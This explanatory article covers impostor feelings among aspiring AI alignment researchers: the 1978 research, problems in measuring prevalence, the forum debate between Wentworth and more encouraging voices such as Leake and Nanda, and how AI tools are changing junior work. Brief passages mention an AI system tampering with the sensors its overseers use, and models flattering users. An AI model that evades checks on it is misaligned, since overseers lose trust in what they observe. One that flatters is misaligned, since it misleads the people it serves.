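# Impostor syndrome and "am I smart enough" worries among aspiring alignment researchers

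## What impostor syndrome is and why aspiring alignment researchers report it

Impostor syndrome is a persistent belief that one is less able than other people think, despite evidence of competence. Psychologists usually call it the impostor phenomenon, since it is not a recognised psychiatric disorder. The term comes up often among people who want to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of them doubt that they are smart or qualified enough, and they have argued about that doubt in public for years. Some participants, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth, think the doubt is usually correct. Others think most doubters underestimate themselves and should start working. Participants also disagree about who should discourage whom, and on what evidence.

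Most of the argument takes place on three linked websites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum carries more technical posts by alignment researchers. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most and is a main source of recruits to alignment research. Many newcomers apply to MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. A place on the programme offers training but is also seen as a sign of ability, so applicants can easily take a rejection as a judgment of their intelligence.

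### The original description

The idea of impostor syndrome comes from Clance and Imes, two psychologists at Georgia State University. Their 1978 paper, *The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women*, described more than 150 women they had worked with over five years in therapy, discussion groups and college classes. The women had doctorates, professional standing or excellent academic records, but they believed that they were unintelligent and had fooled anyone who thought otherwise. Some students imagined that the admissions committee had let them in by mistake. One woman with two master's degrees, a PhD and many publications considered herself unqualified to teach remedial classes in her own field.

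Clance and Imes relied on clinical observation, without a questionnaire or comparison group. About a third of the women were therapy clients, and most of the sample were undergraduates. The women fitted no single diagnostic category, though many reported anxiety, depression, low self-confidence and frustration at missing their own standards. Clance and Imes also thought the phenomenon was much rarer in men, but later research has not consistently supported this. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (Bravata, Watts and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature and found 33 articles that compared the sexes, of which 16 reported higher rates among women and 17 reported no difference.

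The 1978 paper's explanation of why success does not cure the belief has held up better than the rest. People tend to attribute an unexpected result to something temporary. A student who expects to fail and then passes will credit luck or exceptional effort, and so will expect to fail the next exam too. Clance and Imes had read the suggestion that repeated success should eventually weaken this expectation, but in their experience success alone did not.

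Clance and Imes also saw habits that maintained the belief. Some women worked extremely hard for fear of exposure, did well, felt better briefly, and came to see worrying as a ritual they needed in order to succeed. Some hid their real opinions or told professors what they wanted to hear, and so never found out whether their own ideas would have been accepted. Others won over a mentor with charm and then dismissed the mentor's praise as a response to the charm. Clance and Imes added that a woman who showed confidence in her ability risked rejection, and that thinking of herself as a phony let her achieve things without facing the fear of being rejected.

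### Three worries under one name

As originally described, impostor syndrome requires some success for the person to explain away, but forum discussion often omits this condition. The EA Forum's topic page *Imposter syndrome* defines it more loosely as "persistent feelings of self-doubt and inadequacy", often in high-achieving environments. That definition is broad enough to cover three quite different worries.

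Clance and Imes described the worry "I am a fraud in the job I hold", which can also apply to a place on a degree course or a fellowship. "I am not yet qualified" is a different worry, about present knowledge and skills. It is true of most newcomers to any technical field, and study can change it. "I can never be clever enough" is about a limit on ability. It may be right or wrong, but a person can believe it without thinking that anyone has overrated them.

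The two worries have to be judged on different evidence. Someone who feels like a fraud at work already has a record but misreads it, while someone who has never attempted alignment research may have no relevant record at all. Calling that second person's doubt impostor syndrome assumes the doubt is mistaken before anyone has checked.

In 2022, a newcomer to effective altruism wrote on the EA Forum that, after nearly a year in the movement, they had concluded they were "not smart enough" to fit in. They had studied sociology at a mid-ranking university and had what they called an average job. They said this was not self-deprecation, only an estimate that their intelligence was about average for the general population, and that they had not really felt this way before getting involved.

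Nothing in that account matches the 1978 description, since nobody had overrated the newcomer and the newcomer did not fear exposure. Instead, the newcomer's comparison group had changed. One commenter argued that a person can be far above the general average, and able to do useful intellectual work, while still being below the average of this particular community, and that casual reassurance makes this harder to see. Another pointed out that the writer of the most popular encouraging reply had also produced a report of more than a hundred pages on the neuroscience of consciousness, and that a reader who found this out might well feel worse. The newcomer was not trying to become an alignment researcher, but aspiring researchers read the same forum and face the same comparison.

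Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety, describes the fear of being a fraud in his 2023 post *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*. The post follows Ezra, a character with a master's degree in public policy who becomes anxious about AI after the release of ChatGPT. He starts reading LessWrong, decides that most people in the field are exceptionally smart, and hesitates to do anything. Then a major AI governance organisation accepts him for a fellowship, where most of his peers come from universities such as Harvard and Cambridge. He keeps his ideas to himself in meetings. His assignment is AI regulation in China, which is new to him. He hides his questions from his supervisor, works 80 hours a week and checks everything three times. When the supervisor says "Good job", Ezra puts it down to politeness.

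Before the fellowship, Ezra has no record in the field, so it is reasonable for him to ask whether he can compete. His worry changes once he has been selected and his supervisor has praised him, because he discounts the praise. His silence and overwork are the habits that Clance and Imes saw in their students. His ignorance of Chinese regulation is real, not a symptom, but hiding it hurts him because a few questions might have saved him many hours of searching. Ezra is a teaching case, and therapists mostly meet people who have sought therapy, so his case doesn't show how many others feel the same.

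### How common the feeling is

Articles about impostor syndrome often open with a striking percentage. These percentages deserve little trust, and the reason lies in how researchers produce them.

Bravata and colleagues found 62 studies of 14,161 people, published up to 2018. The reported prevalence of impostor syndrome ranged from 9% to 82%. Most studies used the Clance Impostor Phenomenon Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate 20 statements about competence, praise and success from 1 to 5, for a total between 20 and 100. Researchers choose different cutoffs for counting someone as an impostor. Some use a cutoff of 62. Others treat 40 to 59 as mild, 60 to 79 as moderate and anything higher as severe. Others split their sample at its median, so about half the participants count as impostors however high or low the scores are.

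A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many people count as impostors. In a study of 654 Korean Catholics, 24% counted as impostors with a cut-off of 62 and 39% with a cut-off of 58. *The prevalence of imposter syndrome among neurosurgeons in Europe* reports that 94% of 232 respondents had impostor syndrome if moderate signs are enough, 58% if only frequent or intense signs count, and 17% if only intense signs count.

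Newer and larger studies have not solved this. Vera-Ponce, Huaman-Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of impostor phenomenon in medical students*, pooled 26 studies of 9,110 students and estimated a prevalence of 54.2%. How the students were recruited made a large difference. The estimate was 36.5% in the four studies that drew a random sample and 57.5% in the 22 that used volunteers or other convenience samples. One likely explanation is that people who feel like impostors are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, though with only four random samples the gap could have other causes, such as differences between the countries studied.

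The psychologist Kay Brauer thinks that researchers should stop publishing percentages of people with impostor syndrome. Brauer (2026), in *Why we should move beyond treating the Impostor Phenomenon as categorical construct*, gathered 137 samples with 22,552 participants and found an average score of 59.3. The usual cut-off of 62 is close to that average, so about half of almost any group will score near or above it. On this view, saying that half of medical students have impostor syndrome is like saying that half of them are taller than average, which is true but teaches us nothing about medical students. Brauer recommends comparing average scores instead, and these hardly differ between students (59.2) and employees (59.1).

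The objection is convincing. It also means that impostor feelings are a matter of degree and that having some of them is ordinary. People can't use the scale to determine whether they "have" impostor syndrome.

A few of the studies that Bravata and colleagues collected bear on whether people who feel like impostors are less able. One followed 137 American college students through a midterm exam. Students with high impostor scores expected to do worse and were more anxious than the rest, but their grades did not differ significantly. Among 491 African American college students, impostor scores had no association with grade point average. In an Australian sample of 115 people that included doctors, lawyers and graduate students, those with higher impostor scores were less confident on a test but no less accurate.

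In these groups, feeling like a fraud was equally poor evidence of being one and of having hidden talent. Bravata and colleagues do report links between impostor feelings and worse job performance, lower job satisfaction and more burnout, but nearly all of the research consists of one-off surveys, which cannot show which came first. For alignment, it also matters that the students had already won a college place and many of the Australians had already entered a profession. These studies did not test whether self-doubt is equally uninformative among people whom nobody has yet selected.

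### What in alignment could feed the doubt

Impostor feelings seem to be linked to a field's reputation for requiring raw intellectual talent. In 2022 Melis Muradoglu and colleagues published a survey of nearly 5,000 academics at nine research universities in the United States. The more a field's members thought that success required brilliance, the more women and early-career academics in it felt like impostors. The pattern was strongest for women from under-represented racial and ethnic groups. The survey found only a correlation and did not cover alignment. The pattern may still apply there, because alignment draws heavily on mathematics, computer science and philosophy, people on its forums openly prize cleverness, and most of those who worry about entering it are at the start of their careers.

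Competition for places adds to this. One 2025 estimate found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, probably an undercount. People who run training programmes in the field projected 2,000 to 2,500 research-fellowship places for 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many fellowships last only a few months, but they suggest that temporary places are a normal way to work in the field. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, 21.5% had done more than one. Applicants are judged again each time they apply, and a capable person can be rejected several times simply because places are few.

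Newcomers also do much of their learning in public. On the forums, a beginner's first attempt at an argument can appear beside the work of the field's best-known researchers, with votes on both. The comparison is worse than it would be in a narrower subject, because newcomers may measure their mathematics against a mathematician's and their programming against a professional engineer's. A commenter on the psychotherapist's post pointed out that anyone surrounded by competent people from several fields will keep meeting knowledge they lack, even if they contribute as much as everybody else. Another commenter's favourite advice was that nobody is qualified for truly cutting-edge work. That is comforting, but people can still differ greatly in how well prepared they are for an unsolved problem.

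High stakes may also contribute. Many people enter alignment because they believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that belief can make a mistake or a wasted year feel more serious. The EA Forum's topic page also lists perfectionism and demanding ethical views, such as consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. People who measure their worth by results will find it hard to feel that they have done enough. These are plausible suggestions, not findings, and they may overstate the role of the subject matter. Junior academics whose work has nothing to do with threats to humanity also report plenty of impostor feelings, and they face short contracts, scarce permanent posts and constant comparison with talented peers.

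The closest available figure comes from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org, described in an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez, 2026). His team surveyed people who work on existential risks, factory farming and building the effective altruism community. Of 80 respondents, 60% reported impostor syndrome, second only to difficulty switching off from work, at 68%. The figure is similar to those from medical students, so it gives no reason to think that this group is unusually affected. The sample was small and self-selected, and saying that one has impostor syndrome is different from scoring highly on Clance's scale. The respondents were also already working on these causes, and no known survey has measured impostor feelings among people still trying to get into alignment research.

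## The view that the self-doubt is often accurate

The best-known defence of the doubt is John Wentworth's LessWrong post of September 2023, *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*. A LARP is a live-action role-playing game, in which people act as characters. Wentworth thinks that many professionals similarly act the part of experts, and that those who feel like impostors have noticed this. He called this a sometimes useful model, "probably not correct in full generality", and applied it to most fields of work, not to alignment in particular.

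### What it means to know what you are doing

Wentworth cites Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning research, as an example of someone who knows what he is doing. Bengio has an idea of which questions matter, what stands in the way and roughly why things work, though he cannot predict the answers. He can look at a proposal and say that it asks the wrong question or will run into a known obstacle.

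One of Bengio's papers concerns recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. During training, an error signal travels back through the steps and is multiplied at each one. A signal multiplied by 1.1 at each of 100 steps grows almost 14,000-fold, while one multiplied by 0.9 nearly disappears, and the network learns badly in both cases. Bengio and his co-authors built their network around unitary matrices, which leave the size of a signal unchanged. Wentworth argues that someone trying designs at random would be unlikely to find this one, but someone who already saw unstable signals as the obstacle would naturally consider it.

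Wentworth says the median person in machine learning has installed some libraries, loaded a trained model and perhaps adjusted it a little. He thinks this person has no general idea of why things work in some cases and fail in others, and so cannot say why one project is more promising than another. He isn't faulting them for failing to fully understand what happens inside the model, since nobody does. He compares them to someone in a dark room who keeps hitting the same wall in different places because it has not occurred to them that there is a wall. Someone who suspects there is a wall learns more from each bump, even if they are wrong about where it runs.

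If the median worker is in this position, a person can do the job as well as most colleagues and still be right to feel like an impostor. Wentworth thinks feeling this way is arguably better than not noticing. He rejects the usual consolation that nobody knows what they are doing, which he thinks people say to give comfort, not because it is true.

This view defends only part of what people with impostor syndrome believe. The students Clance and Imes described thought they were less able than the people around them. The typical worker Wentworth describes is no worse than the people around them, so "I don't really understand this" can be true while "everyone here understands it except me" is false. Louis Jaburi, a commenter on the post, thought the second belief was the painful one. Not knowing something didn't distress Jaburi, but comparison with people who knew a great deal did.

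### Contributing without understanding

People can do useful work without a model of why it works. Wentworth's grandfather was an estate agent for most of his life and did reasonably well. When business was slow in his later years, Wentworth asked him why clients chose him over other agents. He had never thought about it, but looking back, he realised that he had met many of them through town events and politics, which he no longer took part in. He could tell from his income that his method had worked, but he did not know what the method was.

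Wentworth thinks that how much such people contribute to a field depends on how hard it is to form initial general models, how many easy discoveries remain, and how well people can tell when they have found something useful. If models are scarce but easy discoveries are plentiful and feedback is good, a large crowd trying things at random may produce most of the progress. That becomes much less likely if either the easy discoveries or the good feedback is missing.

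Wentworth did not apply these conditions to alignment in the post, but they separate two kinds of alignment work. A researcher who tests a training method on an existing AI model can measure the result and try again. Nobody can yet run the same test on a method intended for systems far more capable than people. A newcomer without deep understanding therefore has a better chance of contributing to the first kind of work, and will find it hard to notice mistakes in the second.

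Wentworth argued that the main harm comes from pretending. Employers expect graduates to have an understanding that their degrees did not give them, so graduates pretend to have it. This usually works, because only people who understand the subject can tell, and they are often a small minority. But it leaves people little room to admit ignorance and learn. One commenter, dr_s, put more of the blame on performance measures, since a researcher who must deliver on schedule is safer producing small, predictable results than studying a problem in depth. Another commenter, Steven, partly defended the shortcuts, because retrying a crashed program is often quicker than finding out why it crashed, and the employer usually wants a finished project.

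Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to treat learning as their main job, most of which they can do through ordinary work. If an experiment fails mysteriously, they should keep investigating until they know exactly what went wrong. He also recommends choosing some large goals, planning backwards from them, and noticing which obstacles recur across several goals. He writes that after a few years of this, a person will probably have some models of their own.

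### Two explanations of a failed training run

In the comments, Wentworth compared two explanations a researcher might give when a neural network trains badly. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of error. One can picture the loss as height in a landscape and training as a walk downhill.

The first explanation is that training is stuck in a local minimum, a low point that is not the lowest. Essentially the only test this suggests is to restart training from other random starting points and see whether the result improves. If it does not, the researcher has learned little about what to try next.

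The second explanation is that bad hollows are rare in a landscape with so many dimensions, but long, narrow valleys with steep sides and almost flat floors are common. The condition number, κ = λ_max / λ_min, measures this as the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest. Suppose the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. Simple gradient descent will bounce up the sides unless its step size is below 2/100, or 0.02. Each step then covers less than 2% of the remaining distance along the floor. Training still moves in the right direction, but so slowly that it looks stuck.

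A researcher with this second picture can test it by estimating the condition number, switching to an optimiser that copes better with narrow valleys, or checking whether successive steps zigzag. If the picture is right, the results should agree. If the condition number is unremarkable, the researcher has to revise other beliefs about the network too. The advantage of the second explanation is that a researcher learns more from testing it, even if it is wrong. Wentworth did not claim that it is correct.

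Doubters can use the example to check whether, after a failure, they can name a possible cause inside the system and more than one observation that would reveal it. The example also shows how much this ability depends on education. Wentworth noted that someone with little or no linear algebra probably cannot understand badly conditioned valleys well enough to measure them. A very clever person who has not taken a linear algebra course will fail this check, but may pass it a year later.

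### How good the evidence is

Wentworth's argument depends on a factual claim about the median worker, and a commenter, TurnTrout, asked what observations supported it. Wentworth replied that it was "mostly a gestalt sense from years of interacting with people". He had looked at course syllabuses, papers, blog posts and CVs, and had talked to people working on machine learning projects, including at MATS. He didn't count anything, and he mostly saw people in one part of one field, so this is weak evidence for a claim about most people with impostor syndrome in most professions.

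Other commenters added anecdotes on both sides. One of them, Nathaniel Monson, had spent about six months attending the group meetings of a prominent machine learning professor. The professor kept asking whether a model could be made to do something new, and had little interest in why it behaved as it did. That fits Wentworth's description, except that Monson considered the professor an exceptionally good researcher. Someone can apparently be near the top of the field without the kind of understanding Wentworth values.

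Thomas Kwa was more sceptical. At ICML, a major machine learning conference, Kwa had seen many papers with deep models behind them, probably well over 5%. Kwa also suspected that many researchers have models but sensibly trust experiments more. One of Kwa's examples was that PPO, a training method, works better than TRPO, an older method with a stronger mathematical justification. Wentworth answered that he didn't mean mathematical justification, since inventing either method required realising that overly large updates were causing the trouble. He largely agreed with Kwa on the numbers, saying that 10–20% felt about right and that he had only meant to describe the median.

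Even that depends on the comparison group. Another commenter, Tao Lin, thought that most capabilities researchers at companies such as OpenAI understand deep learning about as well as Bengio does, while the median person working in machine learning knows very little. An aspiring alignment researcher who reads that "the median person" is clueless therefore cannot tell whether their future colleagues are.

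### From missing models to missing ability

Wentworth's 2023 post supports only the statement "I lack models", not the further claim "I lack the ability to build them". Readers who worry about their intelligence may take the post as confirmation of the second claim, but Wentworth advises spending a few years learning, which assumes that the claim is usually false.

Wentworth came closer to a claim about ability in December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he subtitled a "postmortem". He said that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He took this diagnosis mostly for granted, linked to earlier arguments for it, and apologised to the researchers he was criticising.

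His explanation begins with two imaginary computer science graduates from a mid-tier university. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding, although Wentworth thinks his work has not touched any important problem. If this happens across the field, most of the researchers who stay will be like Bob.

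A third character, Carol, also studies latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, so she goes back to something easier and finds a reason to justify the choice.

Wentworth blames recruitment for this. He writes that university effective altruism clubs mostly bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who are not skilled enough to see a way into the core problems. He puts the required level of "smarts and technical knowledge" at roughly that of a physics postdoc, though he does not require a doctorate and has only an undergraduate degree himself. This level is well above the entry bar that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, describes.

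The standard combines intelligence with knowledge, so a reader can easily mistake it for an IQ threshold. Wentworth explained in the comments that he considered raw intelligence necessary, but had chosen physicists mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. People usually make a start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools. He thought that self-study could in principle supply most of this knowledge, and that people who try it usually fail because they lack motivation. So even his stricter post leaves open whether a particular newcomer could reach the standard. It does imply that a short course will not be enough, because he knows of no substitute for years of technical study.

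Alice's case also makes self-doubt harder to use as evidence. She is right that she has no traction, but on Wentworth's view almost nobody in the field has any, so her failure is weak evidence of how she compares with others. Wentworth thinks Bob, who has no such doubts, should have them.

### Replies to the postmortem

One commenter doubted that the hard parts of alignment demand the kind of intelligence that physics selects for, and listed other qualities that matter, including creativity, good judgment about what makes sense, and above all a willingness to stay confused for a long time. Einstein, for example, took about ten years to get from his first idea of relativity to the special theory. This may encourage someone who is not a prodigy, but these qualities are also rare. Another participant was wary of this view because they wanted to believe it. They had seen no promising work from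 people on this path who were not also visibly quite smart. The famous examples also leave out people who were equally obsessed and got nowhere.

Leo Gao questioned the dismissal of easier problems. Many academics ignored the early GPT models because they seemed superficial, but those models turned out to be a step towards much more powerful systems. Gao suggested that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might prove similar. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and said it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time. This concession matters to aspiring researchers because many of them enter the field through interpretability.

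Physicists might also fall into the streetlight effect, working on problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter. One critic pointed out that highly theoretical alignment work lacks reliable feedback, so it may produce elegant mathematics that never becomes useful. Feedback is one of the conditions in Wentworth's own 2023 argument. Someone who sees a way into a hard problem may be mistaken, and without feedback they could take years to find out.

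A former alignment researcher called the physics-postdoc standard absurd and elitist, and argued that many science degrees teach the necessary persistence and technical fluency. They also reported burning out that year, and blamed the pressure to just get something done. That supports Wentworth's view that the field rewards quick, visible results. The commenter wanted funders to back promising people through long periods without such results.

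The postmortem divided LessWrong users in their annual review of older posts. One reviewer, almost certainly Thomas Kwa, gave it −4 points. The reviewer disputed Wentworth's account of the technical background of MATS participants and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems people can make progress on, but accepted that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. In *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, the organiser of the vote listed "Thomas's review of John's postmortem" among the more interesting reviews. A second, unnamed critic objected to attributing disagreement to the other side's cognitive deficits and found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting.

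A third reviewer, also unnamed, gave the post +4. This reviewer found the account of Carol's flinch and the criticism of recruitment insightful, but thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste (trained judgment about which problems are promising) can do great work without attacking the central problem directly.

The objections weaken the claim that only people at physics-postdoc level can contribute to alignment, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can work on the hardest theoretical problems. People who meet the standard can also still doubt themselves. One commenter, a physics PhD student, had repeatedly taken on projects without enough background, worked them out, and persuaded a research institute to keep paying for this work. The student still did not feel like a great candidate for alignment research because they lacked concrete ideas about what to work on.

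### Native talent and personal worth

The idea that alignment might require exceptional talent is much older than Wentworth's posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied it to himself in a 2008 essay, *The Level Above Mine*. He admired the physicist E. T. Jaynes's mastery of probability theory and had not reached that level in any subject. Until he did, he wrote, he had to accept that his native talent might not be enough. When he asked a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew anyone substantially more intelligent than Yudkowsky, Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway.

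Yudkowsky considered several explanations. Conway might have had more chance to show his mastery, his talent might be specialised for mathematics, or he might be better at everything. Yudkowsky kept working regardless. He wrote partly in the hope that a younger and more able reader would overtake him, and he tried to leave that person a record of his mistakes. In his essay, he treats a limit on ability as a real possibility, but he does not say where the limit for alignment research lies or how anyone could measure it.

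The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Parable of the Talents* (2015) that innate differences in ability are real, and that denying them can be cruel, because people who fail must then conclude that they did not try hard enough. At school he did very well in English with little effort and worked extremely hard for a C-minus in calculus, and he thought the calculus grade deserved more credit.

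Alexander's main point was that ability does not determine a person's worth. He also observed that people can always find someone more able to compare themselves with. Readers told him they felt inadequate beside him, while he felt inadequate beside the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was in awe of the mathematician Terence Tao. Someone who accepts Alexander's argument can ask whether they are able enough for a particular kind of research without judging their worth by the answer, though they will still need evidence from the work to answer the question.

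## The view that doubters should start working and find their comparative advantage

People who encourage doubters usually think the doubters have misjudged either their own ability or the standard that alignment research requires. In both cases, they advise doing some of the work and seeing how it goes. Some add that a field needs several kinds of work, so someone less able than their colleagues can still do something useful.

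### Misjudging oneself

Luisa Rodriguez describes a decade of feeling like an impostor in *My experience with imposter syndrome*, which she wrote for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation where she works. At university she won an internship at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American medical centre, and an award as the top performer in her sociology department. She decided she had got the internship by saying smart-sounding things, and the award because the professors liked her. Later the philosopher William MacAskill, impressed by her research on nuclear war, asked her to do research for a book. That made her more ashamed, because she thought she was now fooling people about things that mattered.

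Rodriguez eventually saw that her beliefs contradicted each other. She thought she was terrible at her job but excellent at seeming good at it, and that her colleagues were exceptionally smart but unable to spot a fake. Because of these beliefs, she didn't show MacAskill her drafts for months, and so missed his comments when they would have been most useful. She also turned down a chance to make grants to reduce the risk of nuclear winter. She now thinks this may have been a big mistake, because not trying guaranteed that she would fail.

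A therapist helped her design small experiments in which she took unnecessary caveats out of her reports, showed her manager early drafts, said exactly how long each task had taken, and asked for explicit criticism. Sometimes the reaction she feared never came, and sometimes people praised her work. But her manager also gave her substantial negative feedback about her research ability. She concluded that she was a "good but not phenomenal researcher" and pretty great at project management and data analysis.

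Rodriguez was wrong to think she was a fraud, but she also learned that she was not as good at some work as she wanted to be. She needed to know both to choose a job. Unlike most people trying to enter alignment, she also had a manager to ask.

Lizka, who later joined the EA Forum's staff, explains why kind words from friends help so little by comparing impostor syndrome to being sure that something awful is on your face. If a friend can't see it, you assume the friend is lying or looking in the wrong place. Lizka found honest feedback more useful, including criticism. Lizka would make a sober estimate of the week's work, with its mistakes and successes, and then panic and reject it. When a supervisor independently noticed the same mistakes and successes, the estimate became easier to believe. Lizka still had plenty of impostor syndrome afterwards, but it was weaker.

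Praise is easier to explain away than a match between one's own prediction and someone else's judgment. A newcomer without a supervisor can check for such a match by writing down what they expect a reader to criticise before sharing a draft.

### Misjudging the bar

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, thinks many doubters are wrong about the field. Leake had often asked people who considered alignment important why they did not work on it. The most common answers were that they were not qualified and that they worried about pay. Leake replied that the field had only 70 to 300 people, that most of them were doing work unlikely to help much, and that all of them were confused about a great deal. This meant a newcomer did not need to be highly qualified to help.

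Leake's own background was part of the argument. Leake was bad at mathematics, worse at machine learning, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science and a career in game development. After about a year of serious work on alignment, Leake had written ten posts that seemed helpful, at least to Leake. Leake advised starting from the problem, working backwards to the pieces a solution would need, and learning things only when they became necessary. Leake thought that people who read many books first might waste time and lose the unfamiliar outlook that made them valuable.

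Leake's headcount is out of date, since the 2025 estimate was about 1,100 full-time staff. The argument from confusion is also weaker than it looks. A field may be confused because few people have tried, in which case newcomers should do well, or because the problem is too hard for almost everyone who tries. Wentworth, who sets the bar at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, attributes the lack of progress to the difficulty of the problem.

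One reader answered that they really did lack the skills. They had left high school before learning the quadratic formula, could just about program FizzBuzz (a beginner's programming exercise), and panicked when they tried to learn more. The encouraging title had made them feel a little ashamed. They asked Leake to make clear that the post was for people who might be qualified without knowing it. Leake conceded that "yes i have considered it and i'm not" was a perfectly reasonable response, but left the post much as it was. Another reader said they were not qualified yet, and listed the mathematics and computer science they still had to study.

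Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives doubters a more definite list of skills to check themselves against. In a guide to the prerequisites, Nanda and Smith write that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". Their list covers linear algebra, basic probability, enough calculus to see that training a network relies on the chain rule, Python with two of its standard libraries, and a thorough understanding of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A good but hard test is to program and train a tiny version of GPT-2, an early language model.

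The list is short for someone with a technical degree, but Leake's first reader would need years to get through it. That people overestimate the bar is therefore good news mainly for those who have already studied a related subject.

### Nanda's route into research

Nanda advises people entering interpretability to learn the minimum and then learn everything else by doing research. He allows at most a month, or about 200 working hours, for the basics, assuming some Python and introductory machine learning. A person with ten free hours a week would need nearly five months to put in that time. He particularly warns academic types against spending months reading papers before they write any code.

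One of his exercises shows why he is so keen on starting. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model, and records the activations (the numbers inside the network) at a middle layer. The average for the happy prompts minus the average for the sad ones is a vector, v. While the small model writes new text, the learner changes each activation h at that layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength, and has another model rate how happy the text is. If the ratings go up, the learner has changed a model's behaviour by changing its activations. If they don't, an obvious next step is to try several values of α, because the results depend heavily on it.

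After the basics, the learner should spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about originality or publication. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. They should end each project by spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently. They then move gradually to more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks very promising.

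Nanda tells beginners to put off worrying about research taste. A coding mistake shows up in minutes, but a researcher may need months to find out that a problem was a poor choice, so taste develops slowly. In the meantime, beginners can rely on other people's taste by taking a problem from a mentor or making a small extension to a published paper. Nanda also warns that they often become confident in their own ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

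In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) treats some of what beginners take for stupidity as an ordinary stage of research. He separates exploring a problem from testing a hypothesis about it. Junior researchers often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step, and they feel bad when they have neither, but nobody has them at the exploring stage. Nanda also tells readers to expect frustration and dead ends, and says that impostor syndrome is common and that their standards for themselves are probably too high.

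Wentworth recommends years of technical study for work on theoretical problems, while Nanda recommends a month for small experiments that give quick answers. Interpretability's ease of entry has a drawback, though. Nanda thinks the field is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although it still needs people, according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast.

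When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had achieved so much by 26, he said it was "mostly luck". He had joined a tiny field just before it grew, so he quickly became one of its most experienced people, for reasons not closely related to how good he was. He took over the DeepMind team because its lead stepped down a few months after he arrived, and he did not know whether he would be any good at it. Newcomers can follow his advice to create more chances for luck by meeting people, and to accept frightening opportunities when little can go wrong, but they can't copy his timing.

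### What AI assistants change

In September 2025 Nanda wrote that the MATS participants he had supervised six months earlier were strikingly better than those from six months before that. He gave much of the credit to better AI models. This is one mentor's impression of two small groups, and the later group may have been stronger applicants. Still, it fits his view that the tools at the time performed poorly at expert level and rather well at junior level. He thinks anyone entering a field without using them is making a mistake, although he says people who are trying to learn from writing code should write it themselves and use the model only as a tutor.

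He also suggests getting around the models' tendency to flatter by pretending that somebody else wrote the work and asking for blunt criticism. Nanda once got comments on a blog post under headings such as "Slight Smugness". The method gives an isolated newcomer some of the feedback that Rodriguez got from her manager, although a model asked to find faults may invent some.

AI tools that perform at a junior level can also do junior researchers' work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the main figures from a follow-up that OpenAI published in November. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour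 research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

People still do a good deal of the work. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers used agents very little for high-level planning. Those researchers were also using their own company's systems at a leading lab, so a beginner at home should not expect the same results. The situation is changing quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI systems' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

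The most direct evidence about jobs comes from MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. They reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. The interviewees expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to place more value on research taste and on directing AI systems. These were impressions and forecasts, and nobody has checked how well MATS's similar 2024 report held up.

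Ryan Kidd of MATS described the same shift in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said organisations have mostly wanted people who can run experiments on an existing research agenda, but that this is starting to change as coding agents make the engineering easier. The market is still open to beginners, however. *Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay on software hiring, notes that new computer science graduates are having their worst years ever, but that OpenAI and Anthropic still compete fiercely for junior talent.

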